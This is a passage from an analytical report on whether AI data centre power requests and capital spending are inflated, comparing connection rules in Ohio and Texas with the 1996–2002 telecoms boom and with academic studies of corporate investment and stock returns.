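However, more than half of the demand disappeared at the first step, when developers had to pay at most $100,000 and show that they controlled a site. Requests that developers would not back with $100,000 are very unlikely to have been propping up any company's share price.

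The fall from 30 GW overstates the tariff's effect if the 30 GW was never real. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, argues that AEP Ohio quoted that number to the media and never used it for planning. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, by Evans, reports the association's president as saying that AEP Ohio has not lowered the forecast it sends to PJM, the regional grid operator. This objection weakens AEP Ohio's claim to have protected its customers more than it weakens the test, because the association also thinks the requests were speculative, and they still disappeared when they started to cost money.

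Real projects may also have gone elsewhere. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the free-market Buckeye Institute, argues that the tariff risks driving data centres to other states. Some developers may have left because the study showed a long wait for new transmission lines. The Texas queue more than doubled between December 2025 and August 2026 and may include some of Ohio's lost demand.

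Even after this filtering, AEP Ohio has nearly 18 GW under contract, including 12.2 GW signed before the tariff. By comparison, peak demand from all its Ohio customers has been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years. The earlier contracts had easier terms, and some of those projects could still fail.

BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reviewed connection rules in 17 markets and found stronger evidence for making applicants put money at risk than for requiring them to meet basic criteria. It uses Ohio as its example, but considers most of the policies too new to judge.

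Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, requires developers in its first group of projects, called Batch Zero, to show control of a site and evidence of equipment orders, and to make a financial commitment of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. That is $15 million for a 300 MW site, 150 times Ohio's study fee. Developers still submitted projects totalling about 205 GW, according to a lawyer at Bracewell (2026). Commitments for all of them would come to more than $10 billion. Abbott's audit, due in December, should show how many developers have put up the money.

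### Who is asking, and why

Land developers who hope to sell a field with a power connection have no company valuation to defend, and private companies that want to mine cryptocurrency usually don't either. But both have the same reason as a hyperscaler to file a cheap request. AEP Ohio's director of economic development calls the uncertain applicants "tire kickers" (Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*).

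Requests are also a poor way to impress investors because investors can't easily see them. The public record of the Texas queue shows only totals, and the Texas Tribune notes that there is no state or federal database of data centres.

Investor pressure may still matter indirectly. A hyperscaler whose shareholders want growth will look for more sites and file more requests. Utilities are often listed companies too, and a long pipeline suggests they will build and earn more. But two companies were not trying to make their pipelines look as large as possible. Sempra, Oncor's parent company, told investors in August that it supported the Texas pause, and AEP Ohio publicised the shrinking of its own queue.

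### Companies valued on their power

Some listed companies do use their plans for power to attract investors. The clearest case is Fermi America, which plans a huge campus near Amarillo, Texas. It listed in October 2025 at $21 a share, with no revenue and a plan for 11 GW of power. Its shares closed 55% higher on the first day, which valued the company at about $19 billion. In December they fell by about a third in a day, after Fermi's first prospective tenant ended an agreement to help fund construction.

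By April 2026 Fermi's plan had grown to 17 GW and its listing had raised $746 million, but it had no tenant, no buildings and no chief executive, according to Energy Central. Fermi later signed a lease with the AI cloud company TensorWave for up to 650 MW, less than 4% of the planned capacity.

Fermi fits the critics' explanation well because it had little to sell except a plan for power. But Fermi is a poor guide to the Texas queue, because its Amarillo site is outside ERCOT's grid and the company intends to generate much of its own power.

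Former bitcoin miners have also promoted their access to power to investors. In August 2025 Hut 8 announced plans for four sites with more than 1.5 GW, and its shares rose about 10%. The same month TeraWulf leased just over 200 MW to Fluidstack, with Google backing part of the rent, and its shares rose nearly 60% in a day. Investors responded to power alone, but much more strongly to power with a tenant whose rent a strong company supported. These are single-day moves at small, volatile companies, and the lease also brought TeraWulf billions of dollars of future revenue.

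That gives such a company a reason to announce capacity early, but a stronger reason to find a customer. The incentive to announce early probably weakened after Firmus's listing failed in autumn 2026.

### Who pays if the load never arrives

Utilities traditionally spread the cost of their networks over all their customers' bills, so if a utility builds a substation for a data centre that is never finished, its other customers may pay for it. If a regulator thinks the spending was unwise, it can refuse to allow this, and the utility's shareholders bear the cost instead.

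Newer rules move the cost to the developer. AEP Ohio's first contract makes the developer repay the construction costs if it cancels, and Virginia's regulators have ordered the utility Dominion to charge transmission costs directly to the data centres that cause them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the Ohio settlement and proposed terms that would have put more of the cost on households, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers. A company that fully intends to build would also prefer someone else to carry the risk, so their opposition doesn't show that their requests were speculative.

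A developer's contracts don't protect other customers from inflated forecasts. PJM runs a market that sets years ahead what power plants are paid for being available, and higher demand forecasts raise the price. The Ohio manufacturers argue that households and factories may therefore already be paying for data centres that will never open.

A contract's protection also depends on whether the company that signed it can pay. In the 300 MW example, the collateral covers half of the $332 million the customer owes. If the customer failed as soon as service began and the utility found no replacement, other customers or the utility's shareholders would have to cover up to $166 million.

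## Evidence from the telecoms boom and from studies of corporate investment

It will take years to learn how many of today's planned data centres find paying users, but the results of the telecoms boom of 1996 to 2002 are already known. Investors paid high prices for telecoms companies because they expected growth, and the companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that mostly did not arrive in time. Economists have also studied thousands of ordinary companies to see whether a high share price leads to wasteful investment.

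### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. UUNET belonged to WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company that used its expensive shares to buy rivals. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the figure to UUNET's Mike O'Dell.

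Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, found no hard data behind such claims during the boom. His paper *Internet growth* estimated that traffic on the main American long-distance links had roughly doubled each year since early 1997.

Arithmetic should have raised doubts about the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic grows sixteenfold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six. If it had grown that fast from late 1994, each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

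Internet traffic did double every three or four months for a while in 1995 and 1996, and people went on quoting that rate after growth slowed. Traffic rose about sixteenfold over the next four years, whereas doubling every three months would have raised it about 65,000-fold. In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, still cited the rate to financial analysts as proof that American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

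Investors could not easily check claims about internet traffic growth. According to *what happened instead of measurement*, a slide from the internet measurement group CAIDA, the true growth rate took five years to emerge because carriers would not release their data. Some of Odlyzko's evidence was circumstantial for the same reason, and he worked at AT&T, which competed with those carriers. Other estimates were also lower than the exaggerated claims, though the consulting firm RHK put growth at 200% a year, twice Odlyzko's figure.

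SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, did publish figures for its transatlantic link. Traffic from the US grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year, so capacity per unit of traffic rose about fivefold. When SWITCH tripled the capacity in late 1998, traffic growth sped up only briefly. Odlyzko did not regard the spare capacity as waste, because users wanted fast responses, much as they wanted computers that sat idle 99% of the time. Leaving AI chips idle would be far more expensive.

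### Dark fibre and swapped capacity

According to widely quoted estimates from 2001 and 2002, around 3% of American long-distance fibre was in use. This figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is most of the cost, so a sensible company lays many more strands than it needs at first and leaves the spare ones "dark", with no equipment sending light through them. Several companies dug along the same routes, which was a better sign of overbuilding. Prices for capacity collapsed. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables and had once been worth almost $50 billion without ever making an annual profit, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

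Before the collapse, some carriers kept up their reported growth by swapping network capacity with one another. Suppose two carriers each pay the other $100 million to use part of its network for twenty years. Neither is richer. But if each records its sale at once and spreads its purchase over twenty years, each reports $100 million of extra revenue and, ignoring the cost of the capacity it sold, $95 million of extra profit. The next year, the swap adds no revenue and a $5 million cost, so each carrier needs a bigger swap to show any growth.

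Qwest, which had built a national fibre network, recorded the revenue from many such sales immediately. The SEC alleged in 2004 that Qwest had improperly recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue from swaps and other sales between 1999 and 2002, in a scheme to meet projections it could not support. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting the allegations. A jury later convicted its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, of insider trading for selling shares in 2001 when he knew the company's targets were in doubt.

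Global Crossing spread the revenue from its swaps over many years in its official accounts. But it promoted its own measure, "cash revenue", which counted the money immediately. The SEC found in 2005 that the company had not told investors how much it relied on swaps for such figures. Three executives paid $100,000 each, without admitting wrongdoing.

In 2003, a committee of WorldCom's board reported on more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries. It blamed senior managers' insistence on meeting targets, including double-digit revenue growth. Staff had a regular exercise called "Close the Gap" to find the revenue needed to meet the targets. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares, and the company lent him more than $400 million as their price fell.

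These findings are strong evidence that pressure to show growth distorted what companies reported, but weaker evidence that it made them lay too much fibre. Many executives and lenders seem to have believed the traffic claim when construction began, and people who believed it would have built the same networks as managers trying to please investors. Much of the swapping came later, when real sales fell short of what companies had promised.

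### What a new name was worth

Some companies attracted investors by changing their names, which cost less than building infrastructure. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examines 95 companies that switched to an internet-style name, such as one ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was about as large for companies that did little business on the internet, and it did not reverse in the months the study covered.

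After internet shares fell, companies started dropping ".com" from their names. A 2005 follow-up study found that investors rewarded this too, with abnormal returns of about 64% over sixty days. Rau concludes in *Name Changes* that investors in hot markets buy companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

A name change costs almost nothing, so alert investors should ignore it, as they should ignore a letter of intent. The study is therefore good evidence that low-cost signals can move share prices during a mania. However, most of the companies were small, and few professional analysts followed them. The Aalto thesis found that investors did not reliably reward the largest technology companies for linking their spending to AI. The closest modern parallel is probably the former bitcoin miners whose shares jumped when they announced plans for power.

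### Whether overpriced companies invest more

The broadest test of catering comes from Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009). In their model, the market overvalues a company by a fraction α, which fades at a yearly rate p. Shareholders sell at an average yearly rate q. Managers who act for those shareholders keep investing until the last dollar adds only 1/γ dollars of lasting value, where

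γ = 1 + αq / (q + p)

Suppose investors overvalue a company by 50% and half of the error disappears in about seventeen months, which makes p 0.5. If shareholders keep their shares for two years on average, q is also 0.5 and γ is 1.25, so the last dollar the company invests adds 80 cents of lasting value. It adds 92 cents if they keep their shares for ten years on average, and a full dollar if they never sell.

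Polk and Sapienza tested this on American listed companies from 1963 to 2000, with almost 32,000 yearly observations. As a proxy for overpricing, which they could not observe directly, they used the part of a company's reported profit that had not arrived as cash and was unusually large for that company. Companies with a lot of such profit tend to have poor share returns afterwards, which suggests that investors had overvalued them. Polk and Sapienza then checked whether a company invested more in years when this figure was high, controlling for its cash flow and the ratio of its assets' market value to their book value.

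A typical rise in the measure went with extra capital spending worth 2% of the company's existing plant and equipment, or about 7% more than an average year's investment. The effect was still about 5% among companies that issued no shares, so cheap money from new shares can't be the whole explanation. It was about twice as strong at companies that spent heavily on research, which are harder to value, and about 50% stronger where shares changed hands often.

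From 1998 to 2000 the link was more than 70% stronger than over the whole period, and a typical rise in the measure would have added about 13% to an average year's investment. The recent study of companies whose shares moved with AI found a similar effect of about 9.6% more capex. These effects are substantial, but far too small to explain the more than eightfold rise in the hyperscalers' capex since 2020.

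The test can't measure the effect of a boom, though, because it compares companies within the same year and removes whatever they have in common, which in a boom includes most of the enthusiasm.

### Returns after heavy investment

If companies waste money when their shares are expensive, their shareholders should do badly later. *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (Titman, Wei and Xie, 2004) compared each American company's capex, as a share of sales, with its average over the previous three years. Between 1973 and 1996, shares in the companies that had raised spending most later returned roughly 2% a year less than shares in those that had cut it most, after adjusting for size, valuation and recent share performance. The gap was larger at companies with plenty of cash and little debt, and it vanished in the 1980s, when hostile takeovers were common. This pattern looks more like managers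 spending because nobody could stop them than like managers catering to investors.

In McConnell and Muscarella's study, industrial companies' shares rose when the companies announced larger investment budgets. The results are consistent with each other if investors are slightly too optimistic about new projects at first.

Polk and Sapienza found a wider gap with a different measure. Shares in companies that invested unusually heavily for their industry and profitability returned 0.45% a month less, or about 5% a year less, than shares in companies that invested unusually little. The gap was largest when shareholders were paying the highest premium for companies that invested heavily. At the end of May 1999, their model predicted a gap of 1.29% a month.

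In *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) sorted American companies into ten groups each year from 1968 to 2003 by growth in total assets, which include cash, inventory and money owed by customers as well as buildings. In the following year, the slowest-growing group returned 9.1 percentage points more than its risk seemed to justify, and the fastest-growing group returned 10.4 points less. Giving larger companies more weight shrank the gap between the two groups from 19.5 points to 8.4.

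*Dissecting the Asset Growth Anomaly* (Fu, 2014) attributes most of this to missing data and outside financing. The standard monthly data omit the final return of more than 90% of delisted shares. Those final returns averaged a loss of 38%, and companies with shrinking assets were the most likely to fail, so the data overstated their returns. The fastest-growing group's assets rose by 125% in a year, and 84% of that rise came from selling shares and borrowing. Researchers already knew that companies tend to perform badly after raising a lot of outside money. After correcting for both, Fu found no separate effect of asset growth.

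This correction matters little for AI labs and neoclouds, which raise nearly all their money from outside, but it matters more for the hyperscalers. Cooper, Gulen and Ion (2018), in *The Use of Asset Growth in Empirical Asset Pricing Models*, point out that a company's total assets do not grow when it pays for a building with its own cash. The asset-growth studies therefore provide little evidence about the data centres that hyperscalers paid for out of profits, and somewhat more about those they have borrowed heavily to build since 2025.

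Low returns can also follow heavy investment without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will earn $10 million a year forever. Investors who require 8% a year value it at $125 million, so the company goes ahead. If they required 12%, it would be worth only about $83 million and the company would not. Companies therefore invest most when investors accept low returns, and investors then earn low returns.

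In *Real investment and risk dynamics*, Cooper and Priestley (2011) found that differences in exposure to economy-wide risks largely explained the return gap between companies that invested little and those that invested heavily, and that a company's exposure falls while it is investing heavily. *Construction, Real Uncertainty, and Stock-Level Investment Anomalies* offers another explanation that does not rely on overpricing, in which uncertainty about how well new capacity will work lowers expected returns until the company has learned to run it.

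Polk and Sapienza accept that their results could reflect risk. But they found the return gap mainly at research-heavy companies and those whose shares changed hands often, and they see no natural reason why risk should differ in that way. This supports the catering explanation but does not prove it. If they are right, catering should be strongest among companies like the leading AI companies, which spend heavily on research and are very hard to value.

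### How well the telecoms precedent fits AI

**Measured use.** Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, coincidentally almost the same growth that UUNET claimed for the internet.

| What grew | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic, as UUNET claimed | 1998 | 100 days |
| Internet traffic, as Odlyzko measured it | 1997 to 2000 | About a year |
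| Anthropic's revenue | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | About 102 days |
| Anthropic's revenue | Second to third quarter of 2026 | About 5½ months |

The precedent doesn't fit in one respect, because customers really paid Anthropic this money, and it appears in the company's published accounts. But the internet's rapid growth in 1995 and 1996 was also real, and the harm came from assuming it would last. Anthropic's growth has already slowed.

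Rapidly growing use also doesn't guarantee that a company will succeed. Internet traffic kept growing fast through the telecoms crash, but carriers still failed because prices fell. According to Ramp's figures, falling prices likewise offset nearly all the growth in businesses' use of AI in October 2026. Outsiders can't yet see how busy the AI data centres are, just as they couldn't see the carriers' traffic.

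The telecoms swaps brought in no outside money, whereas Anthropic has paying customers. Accounting also does less to help companies raise their reported sales now. A cloud company counts a computing contract as revenue only as it delivers the computing, so a circular deal raises its backlog at once but its sales only gradually. Chip suppliers, however, record sales on delivery, and Wang and Chen warn that buyers may order twice during a shortage, which raises sales only temporarily. Nortel and other telecoms suppliers lost much of their business when the carriers stopped building.

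Many of the failed carriers had no older business to fall back on. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have older businesses, so a fall in their share prices need not stop them building. Baker, Stein and Wurgler argued in 2003 that a company with no debt and plenty of cash can ignore swings in its share price, while one that must sell shares to fund its next project is less likely to go ahead when the price is too low.

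If their argument is right, a sudden halt is less likely, but waste is no less likely. Titman and colleagues found that heavy spending cost shareholders most at cash-rich companies. Polk and Sapienza likewise found that returns after heavy investment were worse at companies with easy access to money than at those short of it.

Fibre laid during the telecoms boom could stand unused for years and still have most of its useful life left. If a cable lasts 25 years and stands idle for four, 84% of its life remains. Suppose a gigawatt data centre costs $41 billion, of which $28 billion goes on computing equipment that lasts five years and $13 billion on buildings and power that last twenty. After four idle years, about $5.6 billion of the computing equipment and $10.4 billion of the buildings and power would be left, so the owner would have lost about 60% of the total.

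The difference between chips and fibre is smaller for a developer that has not yet bought the chips, because it loses much less by waiting. This makes Anthropic's strategy of securing sites first safer than it looks. Fibre capacity also lost value faster than the glass itself wore out. Odlyzko noted that companies sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts, although traffic that doubled every year would make any fixed amount nearly useless to the buyer within about three years. A glut of chips would also end sooner than the glut of fibre did, because old chips would wear out or become too slow to be worth running.

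The companies most like the telecoms carriers are among those that build for the labs, such as CoreWeave and SB Energy, which have to borrow to fulfil the contracts they have signed. Wang and Chen note that a data centre's useful life may be shorter than the life of the loans that paid for it, as happened with fibre. The chip company that serves Anthropic has a five-year lease, which better matches the life of its chips. But lenders to buildings on twenty-year leases are relying on tenants to buy new chips three more times.

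Shareholders and lenders bore most of the losses from the telecoms boom. New owners bought bankrupt networks for a fraction of their original cost, and internet companies had cheap capacity for years. Buyers of a failed AI campus would get the power connection and buildings cheaply, but they would have to buy new chips.
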